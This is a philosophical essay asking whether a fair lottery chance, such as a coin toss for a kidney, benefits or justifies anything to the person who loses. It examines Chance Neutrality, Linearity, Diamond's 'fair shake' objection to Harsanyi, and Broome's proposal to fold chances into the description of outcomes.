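# Whether a fair chance is worth anything to someone who ends up harmed

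## What the loser of a fair gamble can ask

People sometimes let chance decide who gets a scarce good or who suffers a harm. For example, a hospital might draw lots for an organ, or a government might approve a vaccine that will badly injure a few of those who take it. The loser, who goes without the good or suffers the harm, is usually told that the odds were fair. Philosophers and economists disagree about what this reply is worth. Some think the chance was a good in its own right. Others think it was a form of equal treatment, or that it weakens the loser's complaint. Still others think the chance is worth nothing once the result is known.

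In the standard example, Ann and Bob will each die without a kidney transplant, and the hospital has only one kidney. As in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023), they need it equally, would gain equally from it and have waited equally long. The doctor tosses a coin. Ann wins, and Bob dies. The example is plausible, since Elster mentions in his lecture *Taming Chance* that hospital administrators may decide to allocate kidneys by lottery.

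The coin seems appropriate because Ann and Bob have equal claims. A claim, in the philosopher John Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone a good because the giver owes it to them. If Bob were a surgeon who would go on to save other people, the doctor would have a further reason to give him the kidney, but would not owe it to him for that reason. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives everyday examples of claims, such as children's claim to their parents' attention and students' claim to proper teaching. Needing something does not always create a claim to it. A cook who needs an onion for dinner has no claim to most of the world's onions, though she may have a claim to one from a neighbour she has helped.

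The kidney is worth, say, 100 to whoever receives it, and going without is worth 0. Before the toss, each patient has a one in two chance of getting it, so each has an expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. After the toss, Ann has 100 and Bob has 0. The doctor could also have given the kidney to Ann without a toss.

| | Ann before | Bob before | Ann after | Bob after |
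|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor tosses a coin and Ann wins | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Doctor simply gives Ann the kidney | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The two rows differ only before the result. If the coin benefited Bob, that benefit is not included in the numbers on the right. Nobody ends up with 50, which is the average of two results, and Bob gets only one of them. A 50% chance of a kidney also may not be worth exactly half as much as a kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson examine theories on which it can be worth more than half to a patient.

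### Before and after the result

We can judge a gamble ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the result, or ex post, by what they end up with. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, make the same distinction for items whose worth becomes known only after people have received them. One of their tests of fairness is envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have someone else's share. The kidney toss is envy-free ex ante, because Ann and Bob have identical chances, but not ex post, whichever way the coin lands.

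People who care about equality therefore have to say which equality they mean. *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism*, a commentary on an article by Adler and Sanchirico, contrasts equality in people's expected well-being (the ex ante approach) with equality in their actual well-being (the ex post approach). The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve discusses two prospects that distribute expected welfare equally, only one of which guarantees equal outcomes. Suppose, for example, that a coin settles whether the hospital receives two kidneys or none. Ann and Bob each have an expected value of 50, as in the original toss, but now they live or die together, so ex post there is no loser who can point to a winner.

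On some ex post views, the original toss is no better than simply giving Ann the kidney. Suppose it is exactly as good for Ann to survive as for Bob to survive. Then heads and tails lead to equally good results, and neither is better than the result of giving Ann the kidney. According to what Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out, so the doctor has no reason to toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out the value of giving people a "fair shake". Many people share his reaction, which is hard to make sense of on any theory that first values each outcome without regard to its chance and only then combines those values.

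### Three questions in one reply

Bob is dead and cannot ask for an explanation, but his sister can. The doctor tells her that he had a fair chance. There are at least three things she might have wanted to know, and the doctor's sentence could be an answer to any of them:

- Did the chance benefit Bob?
- Did the doctor treat Bob fairly?
- Does the chance help to justify Bob's loss to him?

Hardly anyone denies that a chance can be good for a person in expectation, which is what the figure of 50 indicates. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson makes the stronger claim that a chance of a good outcome can be good for a person even if the outcome never comes. The stronger claim is the one that matters to Bob's sister, because she already knows how things turned out.

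Fairness is comparative, so we can't tell whether the doctor treated Bob fairly without knowing how the doctor treated Ann. Justification concerns whether the doctor has a good enough reply to Bob's complaint, the objection he could raise on his own behalf.

The loser of a fair gamble can ask whether the chance did him any good and whether he was treated fairly, and the answers can differ. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, describe a father who announces that he will give a spare watch to one of his children. Another child, who does not particularly want the watch, is outraged, but the outrage subsides when the father agrees to toss a coin instead. Suppose that this child then loses the toss. His chance of getting the watch did him little good, since he did not much want one, yet his father treated him fairly. Stefánsson and Bradley would add that he valued the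 chance itself, as part of being his sibling's equal. That may be right, but that benefit is different from a better prospect of owning a watch.

The doctor could also throw the kidney away. On Broome's theory, as Piller explains it, this would be perfectly fair to Ann and Bob because it would treat their equal claims equally. But neither would have any chance of getting the kidney. "I treated you both alike" would be a terrible thing to tell either patient, because the doctor should have saved one of them. Broome accepts this. He sees fairness as one moral consideration among several, and here the good of saving a life outweighs it.

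A chance can also improve someone's prospects without being fair. Suppose the doctor likes Ann better and puts ten tickets in a hat, nine for her and one for Bob. Bob's expected value is 10, whereas it would have been 0 if the doctor had given Ann the kidney outright. The doctor has still wronged Bob, because his claim was as strong as Ann's.

A thief might toss a coin to decide which of two strangers to rob. The toss treats them equally, but the one who is robbed can answer that the thief had no business robbing either. Sometimes a justification needs no chance at all. If Bob's body were certain to reject the kidney, the doctor could give it to Ann without a toss and have a good explanation to offer him. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that fairness and justification differ even in honest lotteries, because an impartial draw can still give the loser a poor reason to accept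 the result.

### A coin in the air and a coin under a cup

"He had a one-in-two chance" can refer to epistemic probability or objective chance. Epistemic probability is how likely something is given the evidence someone has. Objective chance is how likely it is given the best evidence anyone could have before it happens. Spiekermann puts both at one half for a coin the doctor is about to toss, because no measurement people could make beforehand would predict how a well-tossed coin lands.

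Now suppose that the doctor tossed the coin a minute ago and covered it with a cup before anyone saw it. The epistemic probability of heads is still one half for everybody in the room. The objective chance is already either 1 or 0, since the evidence is lying on the table and anyone could lift the cup. If the doctor uses this coin to allocate the kidney, the arithmetic splits. By epistemic probability Ann and Bob each have an expected value of 50. By objective chance one of them has 100 and the other has 0, and nobody yet knows which. (Some philosophers hold that in a deterministic world even a coin in the air has an objective chance of 1 or 0. Spiekermann is among those who disagree.)

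Stefánsson allows that the covered coin might capture the intuition about giving both patients a chance just as well as the other coin, but sees a difficulty in saying that it benefits them. Suppose new evidence shows that a woman's chance of survival is better than her doctors had thought. She will be glad to hear it, but it is hard to see how the evidence makes her better off, apart from how it makes her feel, because her situation was already that good. If that is right, it is hard to count a merely epistemic probability as a benefit to the person who has it.

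The same distinction arose in a public dispute about fairness. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman 1996) opens with Elster's report that people challenged the United States draft lottery in 1940, and again in 1970, on the grounds that it was not the random selection the law required. The officials had apparently not mixed the lots thoroughly, and birth dates came out in clusters that would have been extremely unlikely after proper mixing. Nobody seems to have suspected that anyone had intended this or knew whom it would favour. So no young man could have said beforehand that the draw was against him, yet the objective chances may well have been unequal. Elster asked whether such a draw, if it really was not random, was unfair.

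### Sharing out a good and exposing people to danger

The draft also differs from the kidney case because it distributes a burden. Ann and Bob were both going to die, and the toss raised Bob's chance of survival from zero to one half. A young man whose number comes up was reasonably safe at home until the state stepped in.

Some dangers are not assigned by lottery. Suppose a company opens a plant whose fumes give each person living nearby a one in a thousand chance of a fatal illness. These people are not competing for a scarce good. Spiekermann notes that chance in such cases is an unavoidable part of a beneficial activity, whereas someone who runs a lottery uses chance deliberately to treat people justly.

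Expected values can mislead if we ignore where people started. Let survival again be worth 100 and death 0. A resident near the plant has an expected value of 99.9, nearly twice Bob's 50 before the toss. But Bob's had risen from 0, while the resident's had fallen from 100 or very near it. "You had a fair chance" means something different to each of them, because Bob had a chance of rescue and the resident had excellent odds of escaping a danger that somebody else had created.

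### Where the phrase comes from

The title of Wasserman's paper plays on "Let them eat cake", which Marie Antoinette supposedly said on hearing that the peasants had no bread, although there is no evidence that she did. The joke is aimed at anyone who offers hungry people a substitute that cannot feed them. A chance of bread is such a substitute, because a person who draws the losing ticket is as hungry as before.

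*Strictly Eating Chances* (2017), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing by lot, treats its title phrase as a jibe at people like the blogger, who thinks that everyone in a lottery benefits from having had a chance of winning. Wasserman had teasingly asked whether an expectation, if it is a good, gains value the longer its holder keeps it. The blogger answers that it does, and proposes that oversubscribed schools draw a quarter of their places each week for four weeks, so that most applicants can go on hoping for longer. Hope is a kind of benefit, but applicants have it only before the result. The blogger also suggests that a chance has value as a mark of respect for the applicant, but that value has more to do with fair treatment than with any benefit the applicant could consume.

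## Chances valued only for what they lead to

Most decision theory, risk analysis and economics assumes that Bob's chance was worth nothing once he had lost the toss. Stefánsson and Bradley call the view behind this assumption Chance Instrumentalism. On this view, a chance matters only because of the outcome it may lead to. They reject the view, but as far as they know, they are the first to spell it out.

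The view starts from the observation that people care about their chances of getting cancer because they want to avoid cancer. A better chance makes the outcome they want more likely and, once they hear of it, gives them reason to expect that outcome. Both benefits apply to Bob before the toss. If the doctor had been about to give the kidney to Ann and then agreed to toss a coin, Bob would have had good reason to be glad.

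If the whole value of Bob's chance lay in helping to bring about a transplant, none of that value remains once the coin has landed. If he had won, he would have the kidney, and having once had a chance of it would add nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley call such a chance redundant. In fact he lost, and they call his chance inert because it brought him no kidney.

It follows that once an outcome is settled, it does not matter how likely it was. This thesis, Chance Neutrality, implies that dying after a fair toss is exactly as bad for Bob as dying because the doctor gave Ann the kidney, or dying after a draw in which he held nine of the ten tickets. Before the toss, his expected value was 50. Once he loses, his probability of getting the kidney is 0, so his expected value is also 0. Bob never possessed the 50, so he could not have kept part of it.

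Stefánsson and Bradley test Chance Neutrality on everyday cases. A woman wins a lottery and then learns that her chance of winning was one in ten billion. A driver gets home and finds a wheel so loose that only luck kept it on. The orthodox view is that the long odds do not make the win any better, and that the risk was not bad for the driver, since nothing came of it. In a harder case, a patient learns that she has a fatal disease, and then that it strikes only one person in a billion. Many people would find that the second piece of news makes the first worse. This counts against Chance Neutrality only if the news is harder to accept because it is worse. If it is worse only because it is harder to accept, the extra harm is the patient's distress, which a Chance Instrumentalist can count like any other outcome.

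Odds can also matter as evidence, even after the event. A disease's rarity may bear on whether anyone has developed a treatment for it, and long odds may indicate a large prize. Chance Neutrality is compatible with this because it compares only outcomes that are alike in everything except how likely they were. Bob's death, for example, must involve the same pain and the same bereaved sister in each case compared.

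*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017), a blog post on the value of true beliefs, gives the example of a lottery ticket you find in the street. The lottery has either ten tickets or a hundred, with the same prize. Until you know the result, you should hope for the smaller lottery, which would give you a 10% chance of winning rather than 1%. Once you know the result, it "swamps" the chance. A winning ticket is worth the same whichever lottery it came from, and so is a losing one.

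### Chances as goods to share out

People who favour lotteries often talk as if chances were something a doctor could hand out in place of a kidney. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, call chances a "secondary good" that can be distributed fairly when there is not enough of the good itself. Ben Saunders argues that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none.

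Wasserman opposed this way of talking. Spiekermann reports that, for Wasserman, a lottery expresses impartial respect for the claimants. Wasserman also thinks a lottery is appropriate only as a tie-breaker between exactly equal claims. Broome disagrees and would allow a patient with a somewhat stronger claim to have a somewhat larger chance. Unequal chances make sense if chances are portions of something, because portions can vary in size, but a tie-breaker doesn't divide anything into portions.

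Wasserman even suggests that an allocator could decide by a fact that somebody is about to discover, such as whether the number of stars in a newly found cluster is odd or even. As with the coin under the cup, one patient already has an objective chance of 1 and the other has a chance of 0. If this is an acceptable way to choose between them, the reason cannot be that it gives them equal objective chances.

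His question whether an expectation gains value the longer its holder keeps it raises a serious problem. Many goods, such as a working kidney, do more for people who have them for longer. Suppose Bob's expectation is a good of this kind, and that waiting does neither patient any medical harm. Then a doctor who tosses the coin on Friday instead of Monday benefits both patients by giving them four more days of expectation, and would benefit them even more by continuing to put off the toss. This reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, because the patients need a kidney.

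Someone who thinks of chances as goods could reply that a chance is like a cheque, which does not become more valuable while it sits in a drawer. That seems right, but a cheque is valuable only for the money it brings, and a cheque that bounces brings none. Anyone who answers Wasserman's question this way is therefore accepting Chance Instrumentalism.

Saunders's argument from what people prefer needs a separate answer, which Henning gives in *From Choice to Chance?*. Suppose several hungry people have one can of food between them. In one procedure, everybody receives a can opener and then one person receives the can. In another, whoever receives the can gets an opener with it. Anyone taking part in the first procedure should accept the opener, because it will be useful if they receive the can. But nobody has reason to prefer the first procedure to the second, and the people who go hungry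 are no better off for having can openers. So even if people taking part in a procedure would rather have something than go without it, the procedure may not benefit them by providing it.

Henning does not claim that chances are just like can openers, and his next example is about chances themselves. Bob learns that his rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. He has no idea whose name it is, so he thinks he is equally likely to survive either way. If the chance in a coin toss were a good in addition to the prospect of survival, Bob should hope for the toss and even be willing to pay for it. Henning sees no reason why he should, and says that treating the chance as an extra good is double counting.

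Suppose Bob thinks there is a 51% chance that the name on the paper is his. The paper is then worth 51 to him and the toss 50. Anyone who adds 2 points for the chance itself will value the toss at 52, and so must advise someone who only wants to live to choose the option less likely to save him. A smaller bonus would lead to the same bad advice whenever the two probabilities were close enough. Bob might prefer the toss because he thinks it fairer, but then he is not choosing it as a way to survive.

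### What remains after the loss

The philosopher Caspar Hare, whom Henning quotes, writes that if he dies, he is "not significantly better off" for having had a high chance of living. The word "significantly" allows for a small benefit, but another of Henning's examples suggests there is none.

Bob has lost the toss. The authorities then say that they might declare it invalid and hold a new draw, in which his chance would be lower. If they do, he will never really have had a 50% chance, because a draw gives someone a chance of a kidney only if people act on the result. Suppose that having had a 50% chance is worth just 1 point to him, on a scale where survival is worth 100. A new draw with odds of one in a thousand has an expected value of 0.1, and so slim a chance could hardly be worth much in its own right. This implies that Bob should refuse the new draw and die with his 1 point, which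 nobody would advise. Henning thinks he should take the new chance however low it is. If so, either the old chance is worth nothing to him, or survival matters infinitely more to him than whatever the old chance gave him. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the risks people take every day.

Prospects can still be a good reason to act. A surgeon operates because the patient has a 95% chance of surviving with the operation and a 60% chance without it, but the patient dies. The better odds did the patient no good, but they were an excellent reason to operate.

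The philosopher Johann Frick defends imposing some risks on people, including those of certain vaccines, by appeal to their prospects. On his view, the strength of a person's claim depends on the policy's expected value to that person before anyone knows the result. This is consistent with thinking that someone who is in fact harmed is typically no better off for having had a chance of escape. The prospect has to be good enough when someone makes the decision, even if it leaves the victim with no benefit.

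### Whether justice is about outcomes alone

Someone could believe that a chance does the loser no good and still think it unfair to withhold one. The bioethicist Nir Eyal rejects the charge of unfairness too, arguing in *Against Fair Chances* that fairness and unfairness do not apply directly to prospects and risks, and that what happens to people is the only true "currency" of distributive justice.

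Eyal uses HIV as an example. Some preventive measures, such as male circumcision, are more cost-effective than antiretroviral drugs, but a government that spent its whole budget on prevention would leave people who already have the virus without hope of treatment. Those who believe in fair chances may say that the government owes these patients some of the money because they are at such high risk. Eyal denies that fairness requires protecting people simply because their risk is high. He also denies that a given gap between rich and poor is inherently more unfair when a racial minority is over-represented among the poor, though he can still object to any discrimination that led to the over-representation.

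If Eyal is right, it makes no difference to distributive justice whether the doctor tosses a coin or simply gives Ann the kidney, since one patient lives and one dies either way. That is hard to accept if the doctor passes Bob over out of dislike. Eyal could still condemn the doctor's motive, or worry about what happens in hospitals that let doctors choose like this, but he can't say that Bob received less than his fair share of the chances.

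Eyal names Michael Otsuka among the philosophers he argues against. Otsuka (2023) discussed the complaint that a chance of a good is worth far less than the good itself in a Louvain talk called *Equal chances versus equal outcomes*. Otsuka (2024) gave a talk with the same title at the London School of Economics. He does not appear to have published the argument as a paper.

Otsuka agrees that getting the whole good matters far more than getting part of it, but denies that this undermines the case for equal chances. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that Ann and Bob both need. The full dose would save a life, which is worth 100, while half a dose would only ease the pain, which is worth 10. If the doctor splits the dose, Ann and Bob get 10 each. If the doctor tosses a coin for it, each has an expected value of 50. The chance is worth more than a certain half dose because the full dose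 matters so much more.

Otsuka also thinks that a chance matters mainly for its expected instrumental value, because it may deliver something that is good in its own right. In his view, the critics look for the value of a chance in the wrong place. They ask what the chance itself adds to Bob's well-being, find that it adds nothing, and conclude that it cannot matter how the doctor distributes chances.

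Fairness often applies to things that people want only for what they lead to. Suppose an aid agency has two sacks of seed for two farmers who need it equally. It gives them one each, but one farmer's harvest fails and he gets nothing from his seed. The seed was valuable only for the crop it might produce, yet it would still have been unfair to give both sacks to the other farmer.

Henning's can openers are also instrumental goods, and sharing them out equally achieves nothing. But they don't affect who gets the can, whereas the toss decides who gets the kidney. Otsuka (2023) seems to have this difference in mind in *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries* when he says that lotteries make things fairer through a process that materially affects what people receive. He thinks this holds even if the chances are merely epistemic.

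I think Otsuka has the better of this argument where fairness is concerned, but his reply does not give the loser a benefit.

Bob's share of the chances had instrumental value before the toss, but it got him nothing. His sister can accept that the doctor divided the chances fairly and still deny that this did Bob any good. Otsuka holds that a lottery can be perfectly fair even though people with equal claims end up with unequal results. But Broome thinks some unfairness is inevitable when only one person with an equal claim can have the good.

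### Hope, planning and peace of mind

A benefit is more likely to be found in the time before the draw. Bob may have spent his last week hoping, and losing the toss does not change that. Chance Instrumentalists can accept this benefit, because they can count a hopeful week as one of the outcomes of entering a draw.

Lottery ticket sales suggest that people will pay for the pleasure of imagining a win. The blog Equality by Lot points out that at least half of what people spend on Lotto tickets does not go to prizes, so a £2 ticket returns £1 or less on average. Buyers who know this are presumably paying for something besides the prize. A reasonable guess is that they are paying for a few days of daydreaming, which they get even if they lose.

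But hope depends on what a person believes, and belief and chance can come apart:

| | Bob believes there will be a fair draw | Bob knows nothing about a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tosses a fair coin | Chance and hope | Chance but no hope |
| Doctor has secretly chosen Ann | Hope but no chance | Neither |

If the doctor picks Ann on Monday and falsely announces a draw for Friday, Bob can hope all week as he would before an honest toss. If the doctor tosses a fair coin while Bob is unconscious, Bob has a chance but never gets to hope. The blogger complains about a real case like this, where an official announces that a lottery has already taken place and reads out the winners. The applicants had chances but no time to enjoy them, and the blogger considers this the worst way to run a draw.

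The blogger's own scheme, in which a school draws its places over four weeks, separates hope from chance even more clearly. Suppose 100 children apply for 40 places and the school draws ten places a week. Each child has a 40% chance overall, the same as in a single draw. After the first week, 90 children are waiting for 30 places, so each has a one in three chance. That falls to one in four after the second week and one in seven after the third. Families may enjoy the longer wait, and hope may well gain value the longer someone has it, as the blogger told Wasserman, but the chance does not.

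Another patient with the same 50% chance might spend the week of waiting in dread and be worse off for it. Peace of mind isn't closely tied to the odds either. A man who lives near the plant may sleep well while he knows nothing about the fumes, then lie awake after learning that his odds of escaping illness are 999 in 1,000, even though his odds haven't changed.

Early and accurate information helps people plan, while an unresolved chance mostly makes planning harder. The blogger suggests that children still waiting in the later weeks have time to come to terms with missing their first choice. But a child refused on the first day would have longer, and the parents could start visiting other schools. Bob has to prepare for both recovery and death, when a definite answer would have let him prepare for just one.

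Unlike a false belief that he has a chance, a real chance lets Bob hope without being wrong about his situation. Spiekermann describes "retroactive disillusion", the disappointment people feel on discovering that their hopes rested on a mistake. If Bob learned on Friday that the doctor had chosen Ann on Monday, he might look back on his week of hope as a humiliation. An honest toss spares him that. Spiekermann adds that true beliefs are generally better than false ones, especially when the false ones make people too optimistic. Truth alone does not favour the toss, since Bob would also have believed something true if the doctor had told him on Monday that he had no chance. The toss also let him hope. His sister may be glad that he had that week, but he would have had it if he had won too, along with the kidney.

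## Chances valued for their own sake

Some people care about the chance of something they do not want. Stefánsson and Bradley's paper on the value of chances describes an experienced mountaineer who would strongly prefer to avoid death and injury, but who finds little worth in a climb with no danger of either. She likes enough risk to demand courage, but turns down climbs so dangerous that they would be foolish. If Chance Instrumentalism were true, a chance of falling could matter to her only because she might fall, so she ought to want that chance to be as small as possible.

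The child who did not want his father's watch thought that going without it was far worse if he had never had a chance of getting it than if he had lost a fair toss. Like the climber, who values a summit more if she might have failed to reach it, he violates Chance Neutrality.

A defender of the orthodox view can say that people who seem to value a chance for its own sake value it only as a means to something else. A climber who seems to value danger, for example, may want excitement, pride and the respect of other climbers. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this gets the explanation backwards. A simulated climb might excite her just as much, but she would still value it less than a real one. She is proud because she faced a real danger, and she wants respect only if she deserves it, so she must already value the danger.

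They answer differently for the child, who does want fair treatment. They say his father can't treat him fairly without the toss, because having a chance is part of fair treatment here. This seems weaker than their reply about the climber. The child might have been just as satisfied if his father had sold the watch and divided the money. If so, he wants equal treatment for its own sake, and a chance is only one way of providing it.

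### From neutral chances to a rule for lotteries

Stefánsson and Bradley also prove that anyone who accepts both Chance Neutrality and a principle that hardly anyone disputes must accept a rule about lotteries that many sensible people break.

The proof uses the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In this theory, an uncertain situation is worth the average of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely the person thinks each of them is. Write V for how desirable something is to a person and P for how strongly she believes it. Let C be the fact that Bob has a one in two chance of the kidney. Then the value of C to Bob is:

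V(C) = P(kidney, given C) × V(kidney and C) + P(no kidney, given C) × V(no kidney and C)

Each V on the right covers both a result and the chances that led to it, so Bob is free to care about both.

The next step uses the Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. It requires someone who knows the objective chance of an event to believe in the event to exactly that degree. Bob knows that his chance is one half, so both probabilities become ½:

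V(C) = ½ × V(kidney and C) + ½ × V(no kidney and C)

Now add Chance Neutrality. Once we specify the result, the chances behind it make no difference to its value, so C drops out of the terms on the right:

V(C) = ½ × V(kidney) + ½ × V(no kidney)

This is an instance of Linearity, the rule that a lottery is worth the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its chance. Linearity is central to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and it gives Bob's prospects their value of 50.

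Stefánsson and Bradley keep the Principal Principle. Suppose Alice can enter one of two free lotteries for $100, and she knows that her chance is 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If she believes more strongly that she will win the second, she will choose it, and so settle for worse odds of the only thing she wants. That would be irrational. (The principle has exceptions. If a perfectly reliable oracle tells you that a coin will land heads, you should ignore its chance of landing tails. But nobody would value a lottery by its chances after hearing the result from an oracle, so Linearity needs the same exception.)

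Since they keep the Principal Principle, they can reject Chance Neutrality by showing that a rational person may break Linearity.

### The trouble with Linearity

Someone who obeys Linearity can't dislike risk as such. She has to be indifferent between something worth 1 to her and an even chance of something worth 0 or 2. She may still prefer $30 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but only if the first $30 matters more to her than the next $70.

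Suppose she insists that every dollar matters equally to her and that she only dislikes the risk. A defender of Linearity can ask how she knows, since it is hard to say exactly how much the sixty-first dollar is worth compared with the thirtieth without thinking about which gambles one would accept. Stefánsson and Bradley concede that this doubt has some force, so they rely on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that doesn't require anyone to know how such dollars compare.

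Suppose a woman would turn down an even bet to win $11 or lose $10, however rich or poor she is. Under Linearity, gaining $11 then matters no more to her than losing $10. Assume also that no extra dollar ever matters more to her than the one before it. Then the eleventh dollar she could win is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar she could lose. Because she would still turn down the bet if she were richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least the same proportion with every further $21. By the two-hundredth dollar above her present wealth, it has fallen to at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%. It keeps falling so quickly that even infinitely many more dollars have a finite total value. She would therefore have to refuse an even bet to lose $145 or win an infinite amount of money.

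Hardly anyone turns down a small bet at every level of wealth, but Rabin's theorem also applies to people who do so only below a certain level. Take someone who turns down an even bet to lose $100 or win $125 whenever she has less than $300,000. The theorem implies that when she has $290,000, she must also turn down an even bet to lose $600 or win $36 billion. Many people would refuse the first bet, but almost nobody would refuse the second. Stefánsson and Bradley see nothing irrational in refusing the first and accepting the second, and conclude that rationality does not require Linearity. Given the Principal Principle, it doesn't require Chance Neutrality either. A person may refuse the small bet partly because of how she feels about the risk itself, without being committed to refusing the large one.

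### Running the argument backwards

The proof shows only that the Principal Principle, Chance Neutrality and the freedom to break Linearity can't all be accepted together. Someone who finds Chance Neutrality obvious can treat the proof as a new argument for Linearity. They might add that refusing small favourable bets is a mistake, since a person who refuses many of them will probably end up poorer.

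Under Linearity, a lost chance can have value for the loser only if winning is worth correspondingly less. Suppose the kidney is worth 100 to Bob and going without it is worth 0, so that Linearity sets the value of a fair toss at 50. If going without the kidney after a fair chance is instead worth 5, the two results of the toss must still average 50, so getting the kidney after a fair chance can be worth only 95. It is hard to see why a transplant should be worth less to Bob because he won it fairly, so a believer in Linearity will probably conclude that the lost chance is worth 0. Linearity alone doesn't prove this, as Stefánsson and Bradley point out, because values of 95 and 5 would satisfy it.

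One can also reject Linearity and keep Chance Neutrality, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows. In her theory, a cautious person may give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble, so its value to her need not be the plain average that Jeffrey's theory requires. The proof then fails at its first line. She can turn down small bets even if, once she knows the result, she doesn't care how likely it was. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that their approach and Buchak's may predict much the same behaviour, but they explain it differently, by treating an attitude to risk as a kind of desire. The way people bet therefore can't settle whether they value chances for their own sake.

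### What a rational person may care about

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a particular person can count chances among the things she ultimately cares about, which is what Stefánsson and Bradley mean by saying that chances can matter "intrinsically". It doesn't show that chances are valuable for everyone. The climber may rationally care about risk, and the child about his chance of the watch, but Bob may just as rationally care only about living. If that was all he cared about, his sister can't infer from the theorem that the toss did him any good.

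The theorem also doesn't settle whether having had a chance makes a loss better or worse. People who think a fatal disease is worse for being very rare are treating good odds of escape as making the loss worse. If Bob felt the same way about kidneys, he would rather lose without having had a chance than lose a fair toss. The child with the watch felt the opposite. Both attitudes violate Chance Neutrality, so rejecting it allows for either.

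There is some evidence that people value chances. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, argues that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, as money does. Going from no chance to a 50% chance would then be worth more than going from 50% to certainty. This would explain the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds.

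Suppose a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 52.5 to Bob, certainty is worth 100, and no chance is worth 0. In Henning's example of the name on a piece of paper, the toss gives Bob an objective chance of one half, worth 52.5. The paper gives him an objective chance of either 1 or 0. If he thinks these equally likely, the paper is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 to him, so he should prefer the toss.

Henning's objection to a bonus for the chance itself applies here too, since Bob would also choose the toss over a paper he thought 52% likely to bear his name. Bradley can answer that people who prefer known odds evidently also want something else, and that the theory describes their preferences without recommending them to everyone. But these people may simply be uncomfortable with unknown odds, which would not show that a chance is still worth anything to them after they have lost.

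### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The doctor has to consider Ann as well as Bob, and the best-known argument for valuing the toss is about this kind of decision.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that the best option is always the one with the greatest sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains that one of his arguments needs only two assumptions. The first, Ex-Ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for somebody. The second is that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall.

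Ex-Ante Pareto and expected utility theory together imply that the values of saving different people add up. Suppose Ann and Bob each need a kidney. In one gamble, a coin toss decides which of them gets the only kidney. In the other, it decides whether the hospital receives two kidneys or none. Each patient has a one in two chance either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two gambles are equally good. By expected utility theory, each gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. Saving both patients and saving neither therefore have the same average value as saving only Ann and saving only Bob. If saving neither is worth 0, the value of saving both must equal the value of saving only Ann plus the value of saving only Bob.

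Diamond's objection about a "fair shake" concerns the second assumption. In his example, chance settles who gets a good in one option, while the same person gets it whatever happens in the other:

| | Coin would land heads | Coin would land tails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tosses the coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Doctor simply gives Ann the kidney | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

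State Dominance compares the rows one column at a time. Bob's survival is as good as Ann's, so the toss is no better in either column. Diamond still thought the toss was an improvement, so he had to give up State Dominance for decisions that affect several people.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) report in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* that Harsanyi, replying in 1975, doubted whether random selection made anything fairer. Even if it did, he argued, a further draw would be unnecessary, because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each individual, so Ann might have been born as Bob and vice versa.

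This reply draws on another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer chooses between policies without knowing which person she will turn out to be. If the doctor gives Ann the kidney, the observer has a one in two chance of being Ann and living. If the doctor tosses a coin, the observer has the same chance of living, whoever she turns out to be. Harsanyi thought she should be indifferent between the two policies.

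Grant and colleagues show that this depends on treating "accidents of birth" and real "life chances" as equivalent. An observer can instead work out each person's expected utility, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, and then average the results. If the function is the square root, the direct gift scores ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The toss gives both patients an expected utility of 50, so it scores ½ × √50 + ½ × √50, or about 7.1, and this observer prefers it.

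The lottery of birth is a poor substitute for a coin toss. It would make every allocation equally fair, so a doctor who gives Ann the kidney out of dislike for Bob could appeal to it just as well as an impartial doctor could. Harsanyi accepted that draws add no fairness, but his reply doesn't help anyone who thinks they do and wants to explain why.

### Putting the chance into the outcome

John Broome proposed describing the outcomes in more detail so that one can prefer the toss and keep State Dominance. If going without a kidney after a fair procedure is a different outcome from going without one after an unfair procedure, the two can differ in value.

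Suppose that getting the kidney is worth 100, getting nothing after a fair chance is worth 5, and getting nothing without a chance is worth 0:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tosses the coin | Ann 100, Bob 5, total 105 | Ann 5, Bob 100, total 105 |
| Doctor simply gives Ann the kidney | Ann 100, Bob 0, total 100 | Ann 100, Bob 0, total 100 |

Tossing the coin now leads to a better outcome whichever way it lands, so the doctor can toss it while still obeying State Dominance and adding up individual utilities as Harsanyi wanted.

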